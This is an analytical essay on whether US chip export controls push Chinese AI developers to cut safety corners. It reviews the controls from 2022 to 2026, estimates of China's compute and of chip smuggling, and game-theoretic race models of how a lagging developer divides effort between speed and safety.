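# Does restricting a rival's computing power make it more or less careful about AI safety?

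## The question and the chip restrictions behind it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the specialised chips that developers use to train and run advanced AI models. American officials cite national security, saying they do not want China's military and intelligence services to gain powerful AI with American hardware. The restrictions may also affect AI safety, the work of finding and preventing accidents, misuse and loss of human control over AI systems. Companies that build AI models decide how much time, money and computing power to spend on this work, and a company that is short of chips may decide differently from one that has plenty.

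People tend to have one of two intuitions about how the side that is behind in a technology race (the laggard) responds when it falls far behind the side that is ahead (the leader). One is that the laggard gives up the race and can be careful, because it will lose whatever it does and so gains little from a rushed release. The other is that it grows desperate and drops whatever slows it down, which could easily include safety testing, because playing safe now means losing for certain. Both are coherent, and which one fits depends on whether the laggard still thinks it has a chance, how bad it thinks losing would be, and how much speed it would gain by being careless. Nobody has directly measured how the chip restrictions affect safety, so all the evidence is indirect.

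### Whose care, and how much risk

Arguments about the restrictions often conflate how careful the restricted side is, how careful the leader is, and the total risk to everyone else. One of these can rise while another falls, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that without restrictions China has a 40% chance of being first to build a dangerously powerful system, the United States has a 60% chance, and whichever country is first has a 10% chance of mishandling it. The total risk is 10%. Now suppose restrictions cut China's chance of being first to 10%, and China, in desperation, becomes twice as likely to mishandle the system. China's part of the risk falls from 4% to 2%, but the American part rises from 6% to 9% because the United States is more likely to be first. The total rises to 11%. If the United States uses its longer lead to halve its own chance of mishandling the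 system, the total falls to 6.5%.

So restrictions could make China more reckless without making the world more dangerous. But the sum is too simple, because it counts only whoever arrives first. A system that arrives second can also do harm, particularly if its developer publishes it for anyone to download.

The question is mainly whether chip restrictions make the rival itself more or less careful. The leader's behaviour also matters, because the total care taken by both sides depends on it and because a lagging rival watches what the leader does.

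### What cutting corners would look like

"Cutting safety corners" means skipping or shrinking testing, safeguards, safety research or delay in order to move faster or spend less. To say whether a developer does more of it than before, one needs things that an outsider could in principle observe:

- The share of compute that goes to safety work. (Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run AI models.) This is probably the most direct measure, and developers seldom publish it.
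- Testing before release: how long it lasts, which dangers it covers, and whether anyone outside the company takes part.
- A published safety policy that commits the developer to particular steps when a model reaches particular abilities. Such policies are easy to count, but a policy costs almost nothing to write, so its existence is weak evidence of care.
- Safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or filters that block them. Here the form of release matters. A developer that publishes open weights, the model's parameters themselves, lets anyone run and alter the model, and users can then strip the safeguards out.
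- Willingness to delay. A developer that holds back a finished model because of a bad test result gives up revenue and position, which makes this the hardest sign to fake.

A low score on any of these would not by itself show that chip restrictions caused it. A developer may test little because it is young, its government does not ask for tests, or its managers do not believe in the danger. The question is whether the restrictions change how careful developers are, and there is no unrestricted China to compare with.

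### What developers need compute for

Training a large model means adjusting billions of parameters using enormous amounts of text and practice problems. With more compute, a developer can train a bigger model, train it for longer, or try more ideas before settling on one. Serving the trained model to users also takes compute for every answer, and far more when the model reasons at length before answering or works for hours as an agent.

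A chip shortage can affect these two uses unequally. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) argued that the restrictions had not seriously slowed improvement in the quality of Chinese models but may have made them harder to offer at scale. After releasing its R1 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to limit access to its paid service, presumably because it had too few chips to run the model. The same article cited media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be sitting idle, many of them in badly run state-owned data centres. A national shortage can coexist with a lot of waste, and it probably does not affect every developer equally.

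Safety work also uses compute. Testers run a model many thousands of times to see whether it will help someone build a weapon or deceive its operators. The filter that checks each request and answer is often a second model, which uses more compute with every added user. Researchers who study why models misbehave need to train models of their own.

Some of these precautions take roughly the same amount of computing power however many chips a developer owns. If a thorough round of tests occupies 50 chips for a month, that is 5% of the month's capacity for a company with 1,000 chips and 0.5% for one with 10,000. This is the simplest way for a chip shortage to reduce care, since even a developer that isn't desperate has to budget its chips. It does not apply to everything on the list above, because writing a policy and waiting take no chips.

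The temptation to cut corners depends on the safety-performance trade-off, which is how much speed or capability a developer gives up to make a system safer. Holding back a finished model for safety reasons gives up a lot of speed if it delays its release by three months. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer would do it even without caring about safety. Even a developer desperate to catch up gains little from carelessness when the trade-off is small, but a leader may also be careless when it is large.

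### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

"Chip controls" are the US export rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, the tools for making them, and rented computing power. According to AI Frontiers, the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, away from China's leading chipmaker. The focus turned to AI on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for producing them. Japan and the Netherlands followed with similar limits on chipmaking tools.

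Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded with versions of its chips that stayed just under the limits. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, put Chinese purchases of these first downgraded models, the A800 and H800, at 790,000. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* tightened the rules to cover them. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20.

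By 2025 the policy had become unsteady. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it let sales resume, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further. It moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is much stronger than the H20, from presumed denial to case-by-case review, and capped exports at half the volume shipped to American customers. Approvals followed, but as of July 2026 press reports described only a few shipments.

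Chinese companies also had other ways to get the hardware, such as buying it through a subsidiary abroad. The Biden administration had issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. According to Quartz (2026), that announcement created the opening by leaving it unclear whether a Chinese company's branch in, say, Malaysia still needed a licence for Nvidia's then newest chips. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that it did, and a spokesperson maintained that the requirement had been in place since 2023.

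Customers in China could also rent Nvidia chips over the network from data centres in Southeast Asia, which could buy the chips lawfully. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency had begun to map these arrangements after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to them.

The rule that followed in November is the largest recent change, and press accounts of it differ. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The official text, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication, on 19 November. It mainly requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide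 that the supplier knows will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users of shops and social media.

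A second provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American-owned companies are exempt, but the exporter must report them. Some coverage merged the two provisions and gave the impression that the limit on remote access applied only in those five countries.

The threshold for "significant" is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores a little under 16,000. Roughly 760 H100s in a data centre or a set of linked ones would therefore reach the threshold, far fewer than the many tens of thousands used in frontier training runs.

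The rule may change again, because it is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, Rhodium Group describes US policy as standing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path the most likely. A Chinese developer planning two years ahead has to guess which chips it will be able to buy, rent or smuggle by then.

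### How large the handicap is

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak number of low-precision operations per second divided by the H100's. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, so it is only a rough guide to what a developer can do with the chips.

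Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. This figure excludes smuggled chips. A later Epoch estimate uses customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on that estimate, gives the United States 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026, against about 10% for China. China's share by number of chips is higher, at about 18%, because its chips are less powerful on average.

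Other recent estimates are similar. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Dan Wang, a writer on China, puts it at roughly seven to one in his essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026). A ratio between seven and nine to one seems a fair working figure.

Other figures show a much wider gap, but most of them measure something different. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. That estimate covers one company's new output and excludes imports, smuggled chips and existing stock. It indicates how China would fare if it lost every foreign source.

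China currently relies heavily on foreign sources of computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The low end is fairly solid because indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000; the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its findings, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If these were all H100s, there would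 be roughly a million of them, which is within Epoch's range.

Rented computing power is harder to estimate. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, one company, Megaspeed, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants. ChinaTalk offers two estimates of China's total computing power that can serve as a cross-check. The first adds up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and access to Western clouds, and reaches 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second works backwards from what Chinese AI services would need and reaches 2.8 million, though its author concedes that it involves a good deal of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. None of these figures reflects the November rule, which targets rented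 computing power.

National totals may also understate China's handicap. CSIS argued that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one developer to match the Americans, and thought it probably could. Later evidence on this is not encouraging for China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028. However, Chinese developers may have bigger clusters abroad, or hidden ones.

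Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names limited capital as a second constraint alongside the chip controls, especially for start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers that money had never been the problem for DeepSeek, and that the bans on advanced chips were.

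Even so, Chinese models are not very far behind. Wang puts the capability gap, or how far ahead the leader's models are, at six to nine months. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity worldwide has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024, so a sevenfold difference in compute amounts to about two years of growth. Chinese developers have so far made up most of that difference in other ways, including more efficient engineering and training on the outputs of American models. A developer that is two years behind in hardware but six to nine months behind in capability has little reason to think the race is over, which counts against the first intuition, at least for now.

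## Race models: the size of the gap and the price of compute

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of how a laggard in this position might behave. In a race model, each side has a goal and chooses how careful to be. Modelers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no side would want to change alone. These models cannot show how large the effect of the chip controls is, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them. But they show which quantities matter, and that some intuitions fail once the other side reacts.

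### Gap and enmity

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster equally bad for everyone. The losing teams cause no harm, whatever safety levels they picked.

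A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be for the team, compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

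Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader picks some safety level S. The laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under S minus the gap, and its prize is then worth that much, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it accepts defeat it gets (1 − enmity) × S. So overtaking pays only when

S − gap > (1 − enmity) × S, which is the same as S > gap ÷ enmity.

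The leader can therefore be as safe as the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the laggard to overtake. It has no reason to be less safe than that, so this is the winner's level of safety.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the winner's safety is 0.4, so a disaster is 60% likely. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and winning that way is worth more to the laggard than the 0.25 it would get by losing. With a gap of 0.4 the winner's safety rises to 0.8, and with a gap of 0.5 or more the winner is completely safe.

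The loser's choice matters more for a question about the restricted side. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model and found that the loser's safety equals the winner's safety multiplied by (1 − enmity). The loser's safety is therefore 0.2 for the smaller gap and 0.4 for the larger. At this level, the loser would be just as well off losing as winning, so it has no reason to reduce safety further.

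| Enmity | Gap | Winner's safety | Loser's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If enmity stays the same, a handicap that widens the gap makes both sides more careful. This supports the intuition that a side far enough behind has little to lose by being careful. But chip controls could also raise enmity. If they doubled the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the winner would still be a little safer than before, while the restricted side would be half as careful.

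This model measures the gap in units of risk, so a gap of 0.2 means the laggard would draw level by running 20 percentage points more risk than the leader. On the estimate given earlier, Chinese AI models trail American ones by six to nine months. If a developer could save a year by dropping every precaution, that lag would be a gap of 0.5 to 0.75, and at high enmity the leader would still take some risk. If dropping every precaution saved only three months, the gap would be at least 2, and the leader would take no risk at any enmity up to 1. Nobody knows which time saving is closer to the truth, though it probably matters more than the number of chips.

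In this model, the laggard's expected payoff doubles when the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.4, because the leader becomes safer and the laggard was going to lose anyway. Taken literally, the model implies that China should welcome the controls. China's opposition is unsurprising, since chips have many uses besides winning a race, but it is a reason not to rely on this model alone. The model also leaves out the damage a careless loser could do.

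### A model in which developers buy compute

Capability in Armstrong's model comes from nowhere. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead have developers buy compute at a price and divide it between performance and safety, which makes theirs the closest existing model to the question of chip controls. Two equations turn compute into results:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

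safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive a developer is. The exponents α and β measure how much extra compute improves the result. At 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. θ (theta) is the strength of the safety-performance trade-off. When θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its safety unless the developer spends more on safety. When θ is 0, performance does not affect safety, and when it is negative, better systems are easier to make safe. Experiments on how neural networks improve with compute support the performance equation fairly well. The evidence for the safety equation is much weaker, as the authors acknowledge.

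A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. The weaker developer can therefore win by luck, unlike in Armstrong's model. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If there is one, everyone loses an amount d. Each developer also pays for its compute. The model has no separate term for enmity, but its equivalent on Armstrong's scale is 1 ÷ (1 + d), which is 0.5 when d is 1 and 1 when d is 0.

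Jensen and colleagues' base case assumes that every developer can cause a disaster independently, so the overall chance of safety is the product of the individual chances. In their alternative, only the winner can cause one. For example, a leader might be 80% safe and win three times in four, while the laggard is 50% safe. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 40% (0.8 × 0.5) if the risks are independent, and 72.5% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5) if only the winner matters. The independent version is probably closer to a world in which the second-best system is also widely used, and there a careless laggard adds a lot of risk.

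### When dearer compute makes systems safer

The first claim of Jensen and colleagues concerns two identical developers who face the same price. Raising the price makes a disaster less likely if, and only if, θ is greater than α ÷ β. (The paper's introduction words the condition the other way round, but the derivation and the plotted results agree with this version.)

Halving a developer's compute while keeping the split between safety and performance fixed shows why. Let α and β both be 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1. Halving the compute spent on safety multiplies the odds of safety by 0.71. Performance also falls by a factor of 0.71, which makes the system easier to make safe. If θ is 1.5, the drop in performance multiplies the odds by 1.68, and the two effects together raise them by about 19%. If θ is 0.5, the drop in performance multiplies the odds by only 1.19, so they fall by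 about 16% overall.

These changes are small. A developer that was 80% safe ends up at about 83% in one case and 77% in the other. Cutting compute to a seventh, roughly the ratio of China's compute to that of the United States, would move it to about 87% or 71%.

It is not known which side of the threshold real AI systems are on. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off is more likely, but they also cite experiments in which training for helpfulness and for harmlessness scaled about equally well with model size. They treat this as a sign that cheaper compute could improve safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it makes that AI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above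 or below a critical size. So in both models, which were built separately, the effect of scarcity on safety depends on the circumstances.

A developer's system can also become safer without the developer becoming more careful. In the example with θ at 1.5, the developer spends half as much on safety as before, and its system is less dangerous only because it is less capable. The model's equations imply a stronger result, which Jensen and colleagues do not discuss. When more expensive compute makes both developers' systems safer, they spend a smaller share of their compute on safety, and when it makes their systems more dangerous, they spend a larger share. This is because in equilibrium each developer puts its last unit of compute where it gains the most, and the safer its system already is, the less it gains from more safety work. The share is otherwise a sensible measure of care, but anyone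 who judged Chinese developers by it could conclude that the risk had risen when it had fallen, or the reverse.

### Cheap compute for one side

The remaining claims are about making compute cheaper for only one developer. Claim 2 is that a large enough subsidy to one side can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided the developers lose something in a disaster (d above 0). With nearly free compute, the subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about the race and spend heavily on safety. But unless θ is quite low, a small subsidy lowers overall safety, and only a very large one brings it back up. According to the paper, Claim 2 also fails if developers want more performance for its own sake, for instance because they would like advanced AI sooner even without a rival. Most of the companies involved seem to have this motive.

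In Claim 3, one developer is better than the other at turning compute into performance. Jensen and colleagues compare subsidising the stronger developer with subsidising the weaker one, usually by halving the price it pays for compute. With independent risks and a high θ, helping the stronger developer is better, because both are reluctant to spend on safety and a wider gap takes some pressure off the leader. With a low θ, helping the weaker developer is better. Both would otherwise be willing to invest in safety, but subsidising the leader widens the gap and forces the weaker developer to cut corners on safety to keep up.

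Of the model's cases, this last one comes closest to the second intuition about chip controls, that a handicapped rival grows more careless. It arises when the trade-off is weak, because a laggard facing a strong trade-off is already cutting corners and a wider gap therefore changes its behaviour less. The case also depends on independent risks. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger side is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers nearly every plausible value.

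In Claim 4, the developers disagree about how hard safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, it is better to subsidise the developer who thinks safety is hard. The claim does not hold with independent risks, and it is unreliable when the two sides differ only moderately. These limits matter for American supporters of the controls, who might see their own case in it. In an appendix, the developers disagree instead about how bad a disaster would be, and it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. Giving cheap compute to the worried developer makes its rival cut corners to keep up, whereas the worried developer sacrifices less safety when it is behind.

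### From a subsidy to a price rise on the rival

Chip controls are close to the reverse of a subsidy, since they raise the price of compute for one side and leave it unchanged for the other. They limit quantity as much as they raise prices, but that makes little difference to how a developer divides its compute between training and testing. With a fixed stock of chips, every hour of testing means one less hour of training, just as if both had become more expensive.

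Some of these results also apply when compute becomes more expensive for only one developer. If the two developers start out identical, it makes no difference which one faces the higher price, so a small price rise for one has half the effect of the same rise for both, in the same direction. The condition in Claim 1 therefore applies to mild restrictions on one of two identical developers, which improve overall safety if θ is above α ÷ β and worsen it if θ is below. Jensen and colleagues also plot overall safety as one developer's price varies and the other's stays at 1, and the plot shows the same pattern. The ranking in Claim 3 also holds for small changes, with the sign reversed. When θ is low, making compute more expensive for the weaker developer is worse for safety than making it more expensive for the stronger one.

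Claim 2 does not apply to making a rival's compute more expensive. A subsidised leader becomes extremely safe partly because its own compute is nearly free. Raising the rival's costs reduces the pressure on the leader, but the leader still pays full price for every safety test.

The model also gives absurd results under severe restrictions. When θ is below the threshold and risks are independent, it implies that a developer with almost no compute is almost certain to cause a disaster. This happens because developers in the model cannot quit the race, and because the size of a disaster does not depend on how capable the system is.

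The same equations say something about the restricted side's own priorities, although the paper does not draw it out. With independent risks, and for a given level of safety, the pull of the race towards performance and away from safety is proportional to

q × (1 − q) ÷ (q + d),

where q is the developer's chance of winning. The upper part is what extra performance adds to that chance, which is largest in an even race. The lower part is what the developer stands to lose in a disaster: its prospect of winning and the direct cost. The table sets the pull in an even race at 100.

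| Enmity | 50% chance of winning | 20% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (d = 1) | 100 | 80 | 27 |
| 0.91 (d = 0.1) | 100 | 128 | 76 |
| 1 (d = 0) | 100 | 160 | 190 |

At moderate enmity, a developer that falls behind shifts towards safety, but at maximum enmity it shifts further towards speed the further behind it falls. Just short of the maximum, a moderate handicap makes it less careful and a severe one makes it more careful, so the same country could respond in either way at different times. The table leaves out the direct effect of more expensive compute and assumes that the two sides' risks of causing a disaster are independent. If instead only the winner can cause a disaster and the two sides are equally safe, the laggard's incentive to favour speed grows as its chances of winning shrink, at every level of enmity, because its own precautions matter only if it wins, which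 is unlikely.

All four claims rest on numerical checks. The model is too complicated to solve with algebra, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameters, and they accepted a claim if it held every time. They describe the results as robust observations about the model and say they are not proofs. An untested combination could be an exception, but the assumptions are a bigger worry.

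### When rivals cannot see each other

The calculations so far assume that each side knows how capable the other is. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when it does not, and concluded that the risk is lower when teams know less. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both know both. The danger comes from teams that discover they are close in capability when capabilities are public, and from teams that know they are weak and gamble that their rival is too when capabilities are private.

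Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect of public information on safety depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, in which any lead guarantees a win. In a less decisive race, luck matters, and cutting corners improves a side's chances less. Public information then tends to be safer, because sides compete less when they discover they are far apart, and this outweighs the harm when they discover they are close. In the paper's plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer below a decisiveness of 6. At that value, a side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%.

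They expect a race to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed and the United States was spending heavily to move faster.

The model predicts the least risk from a laggard when the gap is large and everyone can see it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an illustration, since most states that could have built a bomb knew how far behind they were and did not try. A large gap that nobody can verify is more dangerous. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles, the US Air Force believed it, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.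 Both examples were chosen to illustrate a theory, and they have other explanations. States may have stayed out of the nuclear race because of security guarantees or the threat of punishment. The missile example also concerns a rapid build-up of weapons, which is different from skipping safety tests.

Chip controls could make the restricted side's AI capabilities harder to track if they lead companies to smuggle chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities and reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its benchmark results. Lawful chip purchases leave sales records, which smugglers try to avoid. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means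 of doing either.

Outsiders have to infer much of China's compute from indirect evidence. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, reconstructed three smuggling routes from Chinese government records, trade data and company ownership. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. As recently as July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that most assessments considered diversion relatively small.

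Even so, the controls probably obscure how much China has in reserve more than they obscure who is ahead. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips implies that China had between about 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, and even the higher figure is far below the United States' total. Cottier and Bye showed that large sites are hard to hide from satellites. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can test what the models can do.

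Smuggling hides the laggard's compute from the leader but does little to stop the laggard from seeing how much the leader has, so the loss of information may affect American caution more than Chinese caution. American developers who overestimate a hidden rival could hurry unnecessarily, as the US Air Force did. Recklessness on the restricted side is more likely to come from a mistaken belief that it is close to winning, which neither smuggling nor its own secrecy would create.

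### Time, exit and substitutes

In both of the main models, everyone chooses once and the race is over. A real laggard can wait to see how far behind it is and change course. Some dynamic models allow for this, and in them the side that is behind gambles. Time also matters because a laboratory with less compute progresses more slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models laboratories that divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers over a period of very fast progress. The rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, and every laboratory's stock of chips doubles every six months. A laboratory that halves its research compute takes about 22 months to get through this period instead of 18. By the same formula, one with a seventh of the research compute would need about 30 months.

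The delay can itself improve safety, an effect that models without time leave out entirely. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds, and half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. A developer slowed by a chip shortage would therefore reach each dangerous level knowing more about how to handle it, without being any more cautious. It would also spend longer at each level, which adds back some risk. The numbers come from an illustrative scenario, so only the mechanism is worth taking from them.

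Nobody enters or leaves the race in these models either. Jensen and colleagues warn that their model probably handles cases badly when a developer would rather not produce at all, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme. Severe chip controls might reduce risk mainly by driving developers out of the race. In Armstrong's model, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, going from three fully informed teams to two lowers the average risk of disaster from 75% to 67%. But a developer can also stay out for a while and come back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experience. A Chinese company could do the same while it waits for domestic chips.

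Finally, compute is the only input in Jensen's model, so a developer that runs short must either take compute from safety or accept a weaker system. Real developers can also write more efficient code, hire more researchers, buy better data or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These options reduce the need to take compute from safety, so the model probably exaggerates how much a shortage reduces safety. They also narrow the gap between the leader and the laggard, which in Armstrong's model makes both less careful, because the leader has to be less cautious to stay ahead and the laggard can again gain by taking risks.

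## Race models in which the side behind gambles

Some race models let the laggard hold a system back, learn more about it, and deploy it later if the race is still open. Others offer a simpler choice between pausing and racing. The laggard has reason to be cautious because it may catch up later, but also reason to hurry because the leader may finish first. In several of these models, the laggard takes risks that it would not take if the two sides were level.

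### Deploying early or waiting to learn

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to be the first to use a technology with a decisive military or political payoff. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. Below that level, the race goes in rounds:

1. Each state sees its own knowledge level and its rival's.
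2. Both decide at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state can deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better.
3. The state with the more capable version tries first. If the versions are equally capable, chance decides who does. The attempt wins the race, causes a disaster or fails harmlessly. After a harmless failure the other state makes its attempt, if it chose to deploy.
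4. If the race is still open, each state has the same fixed chance of rising one knowledge level before the next round.

In the model, the risk of disaster depends on how close the system a state deploys is to the most advanced one it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can deploy a level-1 system at a small risk or a level-2 system at a larger one. A state at level 1 has no weaker system to deploy, so it must take the larger risk or wait. A laggard is therefore dangerous because it can match a cautious leader's capability only by being less safe.

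Winning is worth 0, losing is worth minus the enmity, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. These are Armstrong's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same as before. Enmity stays below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

### When the laggard prefers to gamble

In one case that Stafford and colleagues plot, each attempt has an 11% risk of disaster at the limit of a state's knowledge and a 1% risk one level below it, and the chance of learning in each round is 1%. If an attempt with a level-1 version ends the race 14% of the time, by victory or disaster, then a laggard at level 1 has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster with each attempt. A leader at level 2 that uses a level-1 version has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

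Learning is so slow here that it barely affects the results. Without it, the race ends as follows:

| Situation | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard waits | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Laggard deploys | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Laggard has caught up | 46% | 46% | 7% |

Deploying gives the laggard an 11% chance of victory but makes a disaster six times as likely. Waiting is worth −0.07 − 0.93 × enmity to the laggard, and deploying is worth −0.43 − 0.46 × enmity. The laggard therefore deploys if its enmity is above 0.77, or about 0.79 once learning is included.

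At an enmity of 0.9, the shared risk is over 40% while one side is behind and about 7% once it has caught up. Catching up makes the laggard safer because it can then use the level-1 version with a better understanding of it. At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard would have waited anyway, and catching up makes a disaster very slightly more likely because two states are now deploying early. Below an enmity of about 0.14, neither state deploys until it reaches level 3, and there is no risk.

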